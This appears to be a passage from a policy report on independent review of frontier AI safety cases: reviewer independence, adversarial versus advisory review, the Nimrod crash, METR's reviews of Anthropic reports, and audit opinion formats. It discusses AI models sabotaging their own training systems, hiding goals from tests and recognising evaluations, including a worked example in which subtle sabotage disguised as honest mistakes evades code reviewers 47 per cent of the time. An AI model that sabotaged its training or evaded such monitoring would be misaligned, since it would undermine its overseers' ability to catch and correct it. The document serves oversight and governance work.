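Having a public body appoint the reviewers of safety arguments may be the most practical compromise. A regulator would choose a private team and pay it from a levy on developers. This would copy two of the main features of the Gujarat experiment without requiring the government to first hire hundreds of specialists. The European Commission could already use its power under the AI Act to choose such a team. Reviewers who depend on a government for appointments may still hesitate to contradict it, so the right to publish matters here too.

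### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The main objection to strict independence rules is that few people understand frontier models well enough to review a safety case, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection could leave reviews to independent people who can't spot a flawed test. The more experienced reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found more of its problems, so excluding such people would probably make reviews worse.

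Brundage and colleagues propose applying the strictest rules to lead auditors. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, and the audit report would prominently disclose and justify the exception. They recognise that a subcontractor with a conflict of interest could end up doing the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only. Requiring the lead to sign the findings may help, as research on financial auditing suggests that signatures improve results. The signature would help more if the report stated which conclusions depended on the subcontractor.

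Consortia can make better use of scarce expertise. An accounting firm could examine governance while a specialist organisation tests the model, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. Under IESBA's fee rules, the second firm's involvement in a joint audit can count as the outside review that a fee-dependent firm needs, if each firm does enough work to take full responsibility for the opinion. Joint audits of AI safety cases would use more expert time, so they make most sense where the potential harm is most severe.

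Only some safeguards reduce the number of eligible reviewers, namely bans on shareholdings, long cooling-off periods, compulsory rotation and low fee limits. Central payment, disclosure, a right to publish and protection from dismissal exclude almost nobody, and they might attract experts who now avoid the work because a client could suppress their findings. Companies hiring auditors could already accept all of these protections except central payment, which first requires a fund that the companies do not control.

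## Whether reviewers should attack the case or help improve it

Reviewers protected by a contract can still have different aims. They can attack the safety case to show that it fails and that the system could be dangerous, or they can help the company by pointing out weaknesses early enough to fix before release. These aims conflict when a reviewer who helped shape a safety case later has to judge it.

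### The argument for attack

The best-known argument that reviewers should attack a safety case draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to produce such an argument start with its conclusion, so they look for evidence that supports it and tend to overlook evidence against it. They usually find some support, since almost any system has something reassuring about it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this confirmation bias first among Leveson's criticisms of the method. Because honest people are prone to it too, telling them to be more careful does little, and somebody has to try to show that the system is unsafe.

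Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the bias can arise. According to METR, the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The company also followed up only with the five people who gave worrying answers, whereas a team trying to show that the model was dangerous would have questioned the other eleven. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, and it is natural to ask people to explain a surprising answer.

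Leveson favors a prescribed process over a hostile reviewer as the main remedy. In a 2014 message to an engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson argued that people who must follow a prescribed process avoid the bias because they don't choose which information to give the regulator. Another participant's summary of the discussion, *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, includes the view that safety cases "increase the need for strong adversarial review". Regulators can't yet prescribe a process for frontier AI, because no process has a record of producing safe models. Developers will therefore keep writing arguments, and adversarial review is the part of Leveson's thinking that outsiders can apply now. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case this way, aiming to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

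The evidence for Leveson's wider criticism is weaker. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence because offshore drilling would be more dangerous than most work under any system of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

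### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and touched a very hot air duct. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design flaws introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

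By then the aircraft's safety case was nearly complete. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and was meant to find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident.

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

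The ministry's project team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, accepted the work and later rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The staff who flew and maintained the aircraft had played no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

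Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. BAE replied that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Investigators lost most of the wreckage, so some uncertainty about the source of the fuel is fair. But BAE had left H73 open, regardless of what started this fire.

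The Nimrod Review supports Leveson's point about starting from the conclusion. Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they are managing risk and not assuming safety. In a statement that December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations.

The Nimrod case is weaker evidence against helpful reviewers. QinetiQ failed because it never clarified its role, which let it approve the work after doing very little, and not because it was too busy improving the safety case. An adviser who had read the reports in order to help would also have seen that H73 was open. If the ministry had told QinetiQ to find out how the aircraft could catch fire, attending a presentation would hardly have been enough.

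Inspectors in different fields make the same mistake. The London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose food-safety plan made physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled. The plan also left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused an outbreak of disease. The inspecting officers missed these faults.

### The argument for helping

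Reviewers who help early can change the system as well as the safety case. Leveson criticises both confirmation bias and "after-the-fact assurance", in which engineers write the safety case after the design is finished, too late to influence it. A reviewer who waits to attack the final version is also too late to influence the design.

Hawkins proposes that engineers challenge a safety case as they write it. They develop one layer of the argument, list possible challenges to it, decide how to meet them and make the changes before starting the next layer. In Hawkins's example, the top-level claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first layer covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Someone could object at this stage that the list leaves out a hazard, and adding it would take little work. Independent reviewers also examine the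 safety case, possibly at several points during its development.

The same applies to the company whose coding model writes changes to its training system. An outsider who sees the plan for the sabotage exercise can warn that the 200 planted changes are too crude before staff spend weeks on it. If the outsider sees only the results, the company already has a release date and a strong incentive to dispute a rejection.

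Reviewers should also help because methods for frontier AI are immature. There is no established standard to compare a developer's work with, so suggestions may be more useful than a verdict. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10 per cent coverage to nearly 100 per cent. METR also suggested that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never tune a model or a training method against them, so that good results on those tests would be stronger evidence.

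The last argument is that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future, a risk Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. Google DeepMind published its scheming case and received a long public list of faults, which a company that published nothing would have avoided. Barrett and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by keeping their criticism constructive and grounded in evidence, without dropping their main objections.

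A hostile reviewer could also get less private information from the company. METR might never have discovered the flaws in Anthropic's sabotage experiment if the company had not disclosed them. A company that expects its reviewer to use every admission against it will probably answer only the questions it is asked.

### Where the aims conflict

Suppose an outside reviewer advises the company with the coding model to suspend the model whenever somebody catches sabotage, and the company adopts the rule. If the same reviewer later has to judge whether the rule works, finding that it doesn't would mean admitting to bad advice. Accountants call this a self-review threat and guard against it, and it exists even when the reviewer is unpaid.

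Too much help can also weaken the company's own understanding. Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod project team "outsourced its thinking". The 2017 speech cites a similar warning from the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, where a senior railway inspector called using outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". If outsiders write the difficult parts of an AI safety case, the company's engineers may not notice when a later change to the model invalidates those parts.

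Attacking a case also distorts reviewers' judgement, because people whose job is to find faults can always find some, and they may present a badly drawn diagram as a dangerous gap. Severity ratings help separate minor faults from serious ones. METR rates an objection as minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it creates meaningful doubt about a claim, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion.

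### Ways to combine them

The cleanest solution is for the company to hire two outside organisations. An adviser sees early drafts and suggests improvements, and an auditor who had no part in that work tries to refute the finished case. Haddon-Cave quotes the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that safety cases need people with the skill to write them and people with the skill to challenge them, and that the second group is too often missing. But two organisations need twice as many experts, who are scarce. The Nimrod formally had a separate adviser, but separation achieves little unless each organisation knows its job.

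If there is only one outside organisation, its reviewers can point out defects and leave the repairs to the company, though the boundary between the two is not always clear. METR pointed out a defect when it objected that the lowest answer available in Anthropic's survey was "less than 50 per cent", which covers everything from no chance to nearly even odds. It then suggested a repair, which was to add an option for less than 1 per cent. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR even supplied the wording of an assumption it wanted in the report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale.

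These suggestions do little harm, because any reader can judge whether they are sensible. But a reviewer who designs a monitoring system has a reputation to defend, and outsiders cannot easily see whether the system works. A practical rule would let reviewers state what a repair must achieve, such as "the survey must distinguish small risks from large ones", but not design any safeguard that the top-level claim depends on.

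Reviewers can also form their own view before they read the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend doing this for the routes to harm, the criticality of the case, the size of the residual risk and the weakest parts of the argument. Reviewers could later use a dated note of these judgements to check whether they changed their minds because of evidence or because they got used to the company's way of thinking. METR went further in its Frontier Risk Report by writing its own risk assessment instead of responding to a developer's. This method protects reviewers from the developer's assumptions but not from commercial pressure, and it takes extra time.

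### What changed between METR's paired reviews

METR has twice published a pair of reviews of an Anthropic document, one of the original and one that took account of revisions. The pairs, from March and May 2026, show what a company fixes when a reviewer shares objections before publishing them.

| | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March | Section on automated research, May |
|---|---|---|
| First review covers | The version of 11 February | The text as it stood on 27 April |
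| Anthropic saw METR's objections | 25 February, in a draft review | 25 March, in a list; 14 April, in a draft review |
| Second review covers | A revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March | Changes that METR expected Anthropic to make |
| Significant objections removed | 2 | 1 |
| Minor objections removed | 6 | 1 |
| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agreed both times | Agreed both times, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

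The first significant objection that METR removed in March concerned how a model might acquire dangerous goals. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that other stages of training could also produce them. The second was that Anthropic should say more clearly, ideally in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. After the revisions, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its current training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

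METR's two main objections remained after the revision, because Anthropic could not have answered them by redrafting. It would have needed to study how often Opus 4.6 recognised alignment tests as tests, and to find better evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic had six days between receiving the draft review and sending back its revision. In both reviews, METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

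Publishing both versions also shows how the reviewer's position changed. In February METR thought Opus 4.6 differed enough from Opus 4.5 that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. In March it said only that the difference was "plausibly" large enough, and it dropped a request for experiments to support Anthropic's view. METR's list of removed objections does not mention this change, because the objection remained in a weaker form. METR says in general terms that it updated a few objections that Anthropic had partly resolved, but readers cannot tell what persuaded it here.

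The revisions in May were smaller. One corrected the missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no", which belonged to one of the five people who first gave worrying answers. METR had written in March that all five changed their answers, so it found the error only when it returned to the survey with more material. The other revision added the word "modest" to a description of the improvements that the survey asked participants to imagine.

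An accurate count does not make the survey much more informative. Fifteen people put the chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher below 50 per cent, but all of them could have thought it was 40 per cent. METR therefore still objected to the survey's design and to the argument built on it.

The second May review also has a procedural weakness, because METR removed the two objections before seeing the final text, expecting Anthropic to make the changes. It promised another review if the published version differed in ways that mattered. Closing an objection only after checking the revised text would be safer, particularly with a less cooperative company.

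METR advises readers to use the first review in each pair, for both the sabotage report and the section on automated research, because it covers the document as METR originally received it. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know how careful the company was without help, but a director deciding whether to rely on the revised argument also needs the second review.

### One finding, from objection to residual doubt

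Paired reviews show the start and end of an exchange, and a public log would show the steps between them. METR's appendices come close to such a log, since they list each objection METR removed, quote the passage concerned and rate the severity. METR also labels objections that it dropped because of private correspondence. But the appendices do not include Anthropic's replies or the new wording.

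The coding example shows how a fuller log might work. The company has argued that it will suspend the model as soon as anyone catches a harmful change. Its original exercise used 200 crude changes. It now also has results for 200 subtler ones, of which code reviewers caught 170.

| Date | Entry by | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Outside reviewer | The exercises recorded whether code reviewers rejected each change, but not whether they recognised sabotage. If they take it for an honest mistake, the model stays in use and can try again. This affects the top-level claim. | Open, significant |
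| 6 March | Company | Disagrees. All code reviewers have had training in recognising sabotage. | Disputed |
| 9 March | Outside reviewer | Training does not show what people do in practice. Requests the notes that code reviewers wrote during both exercises. | Open |
| 16 March | Company | Code reviewers reported 147 of the 196 crude changes they caught as possible sabotage, but only 34 of the 170 subtle ones. Accepts the objection. | Accepted |
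| 30 March | Company | New rule: staff suspend the model after any rejected change that would have harmed the training system, whatever its apparent cause. Old and new text attached. | Revised |
| 20 April | Outside reviewer | Planted 20 changes disguised as honest mistakes, without warning. Code reviewers rejected 17, and staff suspended the model each time. | Closed |
| 24 April | Company's board committee | False alarms may tempt managers to relax the rule before a product launch. Accepts this doubt for three months and will receive monthly figures. | Residual doubt |

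The notes that the reviewer requested on 9 March make a large difference. Each attempt at sabotage can get through, lead to suspension, or pass for a mistake, in which case the model tries again. If the model keeps trying and each attempt has the same chances, the probability that it eventually succeeds is:

changes missed ÷ (changes missed + changes reported as sabotage)

For crude sabotage this is 4 ÷ (4 + 147), or about 2.6 per cent, not much worse than the 2 per cent in the company's argument. For subtle sabotage it is 30 ÷ (30 + 34), or about 47 per cent. Without the notes, a reviewer could easily have rated the objection minor.

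Under the new rule, the model gets no further attempts after a rejection, so its chance of success falls to the miss rate on a single attempt, which is still 15 per cent for subtle sabotage. This closes the objection about suspension, but the miss rate needs its own entry in the log, and the reviewer cannot endorse the top-level claim until that entry is closed.

A few rules would make such a log trustworthy. Only the outside reviewer should be able to close an objection, although the company may record that it disagrees. The company decides whether to accept any remaining doubt, because it is responsible for running the system. Nobody should delete old entries. The company can withhold the planted changes from the public, as long as the log shows that it did so.

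Each entry should also name the claims it affects. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections in its August report without changing its conclusions. If each entry named the affected claims, readers could see whether the company had reconsidered them or merely acknowledged the objection.

### Which approach suits which stage

Reviewers' help is most useful while the company is designing the system and drafting its argument. Advisers can speak freely at that stage because mistakes are easy to fix and nobody is relying on a verdict. Anyone who designs an important safeguard should not later take part in judging it.

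After the company completes its safety case and before it decides on release, a team that did not help write the case should attack it. The team should first make its own list of routes to harm, then record the case's defects in a log. The same team can check the company's repairs, because it knows what it objected to and did not design the repairs. After release, the company should publish the log and both versions of the review so that other experts can continue the attack.

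Many companies will find only one qualified outside team. If the possible harm is severe, that team should attack the safety case, because the developer's own staff can help improve it and know the system better than any outsider, but they cannot challenge it independently. For a less critical case, one team could reasonably do both jobs if it kept a public log and another expert checked the objections it had closed.

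This division of labour rests on reasoning and a handful of cases. Nobody appears to have given the same AI safety case to one team told to attack it and another told to improve it, and compared the errors they found. METR's paired reviews show that Anthropic corrected its documents, but not that it changed any safeguard as a result. No one has measured whether harsh public reviews lead developers to publish less. Researchers could start by comparing what companies disclose before and after a critical review, although a change might also reflect new laws or growing commercial secrecy.

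## What a review concludes and what follows from it

Someone has to act on what reviewers find, whether they attack a safety case or help improve it. So far, METR has used its own scales to grade Anthropic's claims. Accountants choose from a short list of standard conclusions, so an experienced reader can tell at once how serious a problem is. Safety case reviewers could borrow much of that list, though parts of it need changing.

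### The forms a conclusion can take

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for accountants who check something other than past financial accounts, such as a company's emissions. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), these checks provide one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, then gives an opinion that the information meets the agreed criteria. For limited assurance, the accountant does less, perhaps interviewing staff but testing few controls, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a serious error.

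Limited assurance suits safety cases badly because the developer has the burden of proof, and a reviewer who found no fault has not shown that the argument works. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for their lowest AI Assurance Level in this negative form: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Its value depends on how thoroughly the reviewers looked, which is why the sample also mentions three weeks of work and the type of access. IAASB notes that the consequences of a wrong conclusion can be so serious that readers need reasonable assurance. Claims about catastrophic harm surely need it, but few reviewers could honestly offer it today.

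At either level, the accountant gives a clean opinion if they find no material problem. For a contained problem, they give a qualified opinion, approving everything "except for" that problem. For a pervasive error, they give an adverse opinion. If they cannot get enough evidence and the gap is pervasive, they withhold an opinion or resign.

| Conclusion | A sentence that a reviewer could sign in the coding example |
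|---|---|
| Clean, limited assurance | "In four weeks, using the documents and tests listed below, we found nothing to suggest that the evidence fails to support the company's claim." |
| Clean, reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the evidence supports the claim that the model is very unlikely to get a harmful change into the training system during six months of this use." |
| Qualified | "In our opinion, the evidence supports the claim, except for the weekend team's use of the model, because we could not examine that team's records." |
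| Adverse | "The evidence does not support the claim, because code reviewers missed 15 per cent of subtle sabotage." |
| Withheld | "The company did not let us examine or repeat the sabotage exercise, so we express no conclusion on the claim." |

Qualified opinions need particular care because sabotage could get in through a single unchecked team, whereas an error about one warehouse may leave the rest of a company's accounts intact. The qualified sentence in the table is therefore useful only if the weekend team stops using the model until someone has checked its records.

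When a reviewer lacks some evidence and also knows of a flaw, the IAASB requires the report to describe both. This prevents a company from obscuring the flaw by refusing access to other evidence.

Safety reviews need one conclusion about the argument and another about the risk, where accountants often give a single conclusion. In May 2026 METR assessed five of Anthropic's claims about automated research. It agreed with four, including the claim that the risk was very low. It was "uncertain" about the other, that Claude Opus 4.6's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low for now. A single opinion would have left out either the agreement about the risk or the doubt about the reasoning. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate matters, so a reviewer could give both and state the evidence for each.

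Reviewers should be wary of claiming to follow accounting standards in full. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), an accountant may take on sustainability assurance work only if the company has used suitable criteria, such as a recognised reporting framework. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent. If a reviewer uses the company's own danger thresholds as criteria, a clean opinion means only that the company met its own standard, and the reviewer should say so in the report.

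### What the report should disclose

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with detailed documentation where confidentiality allows. Adding the access and independence problems described earlier gives a fuller list:

| Disclosure | Entry in the coding example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Sabotage of the training system by the model; excludes theft of its weights and misuse by customers |
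| Model versions | The version that engineers have used since 1 March, with its permissions on that date |
| Access | The unredacted case, both sets of planted changes, the log of exceptions and six interviews |
| Evidence that the company refused | Records of one past incident; the company cited privacy law; the conclusion excludes the team involved |
| Methods and criteria | Repeated the exercise with 200 subtler changes; judged the result against a limit agreed in advance |
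| Disagreements | The company thinks the subtler changes were unrealistic; its full reply is attached |
| Conflicts of interest | A fixed fee worth 9 per cent of the firm's income; no reviewer owns shares in the company |
| Validity | Six months, or until the model gains new permissions |

METR already discloses much of this. Its May review lists the dates on which Anthropic saw each draft, and a footnote says the conclusions do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a different Anthropic model. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its judgement. METR's assessment of four companies begins by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Every reviewer for whom that statement is true could easily include it.

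The IAASB also requires reports to separate the conclusion clearly from any recommendations. Otherwise a company could present an adverse opinion as a list of helpful suggestions.

One drawback of the standard wording is that people copy it without thinking. IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) considers the risk that its samples will encourage boilerplate. Its sample report for a withheld opinion omits the summary of work, perhaps because a long list of procedures could make a report with no conclusion look reassuring. A safety reviewer who withholds an opinion should still list what the company refused to provide, since outsiders may learn more from that than from anything else in the report.

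### Who receives the findings

Managers can fix faults fastest, but they have the most reason to play them down. A board committee, such as the one that receives auditors' reports under the White House accord, can overrule managers and delay a release. It needs the full report to do so. Brundage and colleagues would give that report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. Other employees could read a lightly redacted version, and some might notice errors that the reviewer missed.

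A body that has the power to request an external review may not use it. Anthropic's oversight trust could request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

A regulator's powers depend on the law. The European Commission could use a reviewer's findings when deciding whether to restrict a model. In California, the attorney general could use them as evidence that a company had broken its published framework. The public can't compel a company to act, but customers can buy from someone else, insurers can raise their prices and researchers can look for further faults. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence, which would give at least one customer real influence.

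Homewood and colleagues set out the case for keeping findings private. Staff may speak more openly, and a bad result does less damage to the company's reputation. Nuclear operators, for example, keep the results of reviews by their industry association confidential, although a plant may announce that a review took place. Secrecy is harder to defend when the people at risk have no part in the company's decisions. At a minimum, the reviewer should write a public summary with the signed conclusions.

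### Advice, a duty to answer, or a power to block

Most reviews of frontier AI are advisory, so the company doesn't have to act on the findings. This makes reviews easier to arrange and prevents a mistaken reviewer from blocking a useful product, but it gives the company little reason to fix anything. Homewood and colleagues think companies may find this approach appealing for a first review, but acknowledge that its incentives are weak.

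A duty to answer would require the company to respond in writing to every serious finding before release, either by fixing the problem or by explaining why it intends to go ahead anyway. The company would still decide whether to release, so the system could tolerate some mistakes by reviewers. In the coding example, a director would have to sign an explanation of why missing 15 per cent of subtle sabotage was acceptable, and would probably find that uncomfortable. Companies might learn to write polished answers that change nothing, so reviewers should be able to comment on the answers, and the company should publish both.

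Only the power to block releases can stop a company determined to release a dangerous model. Nuclear regulators have this power over the plants they license. If private reviewers had it, they could hold up products worth billions of dollars, and companies would try even harder to find lenient reviewers. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a company with a safe model might struggle to find another qualified team to overturn a bad decision.

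A company could instead promise in advance to pause certain activities until it had fixed its failures. Homewood and colleagues warn that it might then rush out inadequate fixes, or count only the findings it agreed with.

For now, requiring developers to respond to a review's findings is a sensible minimum. It adds little work, and review methods are too immature for every verdict to be final. For the most severe harms, a regulator should also be able to stop a release if the reviewer gives an adverse opinion or withholds one. This would leave the reviewer to judge the evidence and the regulator to decide how much risk other people should have to bear.

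### When developer and reviewer disagree

Many disagreements are about facts, and more evidence can settle them. For example, the company may object that the outside team wrote its subtle sabotage using internal documents that the model cannot read, in which case the 15 per cent miss rate may be too high. The reviewer can check the model's permissions and, if the company is right, repeat the exercise without those documents. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies set opportunities to correct errors and respond to draft conclusions, and keeping a record of what the companies say so that a reviewer cannot quietly soften a finding.

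They recommend arbitration for disputes that this process cannot resolve, as long as it does not delay the whole audit. An arbitrator could decide whether a redaction protects a genuine trade secret, or whether the contract entitled the reviewer to a document. Arbitration would help less with a dispute about whether a model that behaves well in tests would also do so elsewhere, because the arbitrator would probably know less about the subject than either side.

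If the company disagrees with the reviewer's conclusion, the reviewer should keep it and the company should publish its reply alongside. Anthropic did something similar with its pilot sabotage report in 2025. The report team largely agreed with the internal and external reviews but did not endorse every concern, and it published all three documents without waiting for consensus.

The board still has to decide whether to release the model. Because the developer has the burden of proof, directors should treat a disputed claim as unsupported unless the developer produces better evidence. The developer could also commission a second review, provided it published both.

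### When to review, and how long a conclusion lasts

A safety case makes claims about the future, so a reviewer's conclusion that was correct when issued may be wrong within days. An accountant's opinion on last year's figures, by contrast, does not become wrong because of what the company does later, and under the IAASB's standard the accountant has no duty to carry out further checks after signing.

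A review before release can change the release decision, but the company may alter the model after the reviewers finish, and an approaching launch puts pressure on everyone involved. Reviewers who wait until after release can use evidence from real customers, but they are too late to prevent the first harm. For severe risks, reviewers should assess the safety argument before release and check afterwards whether its assumptions hold.

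Homewood and colleagues point out that staff may behave unusually well when they expect a review. Scheduling reviews around releases turns this into an advantage, because people are then most careful when the stakes are highest. Yearly reviews cover long gaps between releases. A company that can choose its own review date may wait until its record looks good.

Even prompt reviews become dated. METR's assessment of four companies covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 but came out in May. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap Mowshowitz considered long at the current pace of development.

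Some findings last longer than others. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour decays fastest, because models change and people find new ways around safeguards. Assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. At the coding company, a finding about who has authority to suspend the model might hold for a year, while the miss rate might be out of date as soon as a new model arrives. Each finding therefore needs its own expiry date and its own list of events that would end it early:

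| Event | What may no longer be true | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Code reviewers catch its sabotage | The sabotage exercise, and any claim that relies on the old model's limits |
| A new tool or permission | The model has no other route into the training system | Permissions and access logs |
| An incident or near miss | Whatever claim the incident contradicts | That claim and everything that depends on it |
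| Much more code for each reviewer to check | Every change gets careful attention | Workloads, and a new sample of reviewed changes |

Brundage and colleagues want a review's conclusion to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically when an important assumption fails. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule. But nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system must be to trigger the rule, and if every small update triggered it, almost no conclusion would stay in force. The reviewer and the company should agree on specific triggers before release, such as any new permission to edit training code.

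### The capacity problem

Frequent reviews need many more reviewers. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took Barrett and colleagues roughly four person-months for one round. Suppose a company releases four models in seven weeks. One round for each would take 16 person-months of work, and seven weeks is about 1.6 months:

16 person-months ÷ 1.6 months = 10 full-time reviewers

That covers one company and one safety case per model, with no time to check the company's replies. If all six signatories of the accord released models at that pace, they would need about 60 reviewers. At one major release every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues cite, they would need only about seven reviewers.

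The figure of four person-months may be too high for an experienced team with the company's help, or too low for a review with deep access. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took more than six person-months and dealt with a single question.

Hiring more reviewers would not remove the delay. If ten reviewers split into four teams, each team would need about seven weeks, so the review of the first model would appear around the time of the fourth release.

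Similar models could share a safety case to reduce the work of review. Anthropic argued in 2025 that its pilot assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope (METR, 2025). If the first of the four models received a full review and each of the next three needed only half a person-month of checks, the total would fall to 5.5 person-months, or between three and four full-time reviewers.

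If reviewers compare each model only with the one before, small differences can accumulate until the fourth model is very different from the first, even though every model passed its check. Reviewers should compare every new model with the last one that had a full review. They should also look beyond the original tests, which can miss a change in behaviour, as happened with Gemini 3.

Continuous review is another answer. Reviewers who stay with a company, as they would at the higher AI Assurance Levels, do not have to relearn its systems each time and can notice changes as they happen. Software could alert them when someone gives the model a new permission, though a person would still have to work out how the change affects the safety case's argument. METR has begun to repeat its company-wide assessments, with a second exercise from August to October 2026. These assessments are still periodic,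 but more frequent than an annual audit.

With so few experts, companies will probably have to combine these methods. Auditors could do a full review once a year and after any major jump in ability, with short checks for similar models and automatic alerts in between. If even that is impossible, the company can release models less often or accept that it is releasing some without a current review, and it should tell the public which.

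### When a review reassures too much

As the biological weapons example showed, readers may find a published review more reassuring than the reviewer intended. The company should therefore have to quote the signed conclusion in full, with the model version and expiry date.

Companies can also choose which reviews the public sees. Suppose a weak safety case has a 30 per cent chance of getting a clean opinion from any one team, and a company quietly commissions reviews from three teams. If the teams' errors are independent, the chance that at least one gives a clean opinion is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The company could publish that review and keep the others private. Announcing every review before it begins would make this much harder.

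Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, updated as the facts change, that would list each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. It could also include expired opinions and reviews that a company started but never published. Over time, readers could see how often each reviewer gave an adverse opinion or withheld one. If a reviewer had done neither in dozens of difficult cases, its next clean opinion would deserve less weight.
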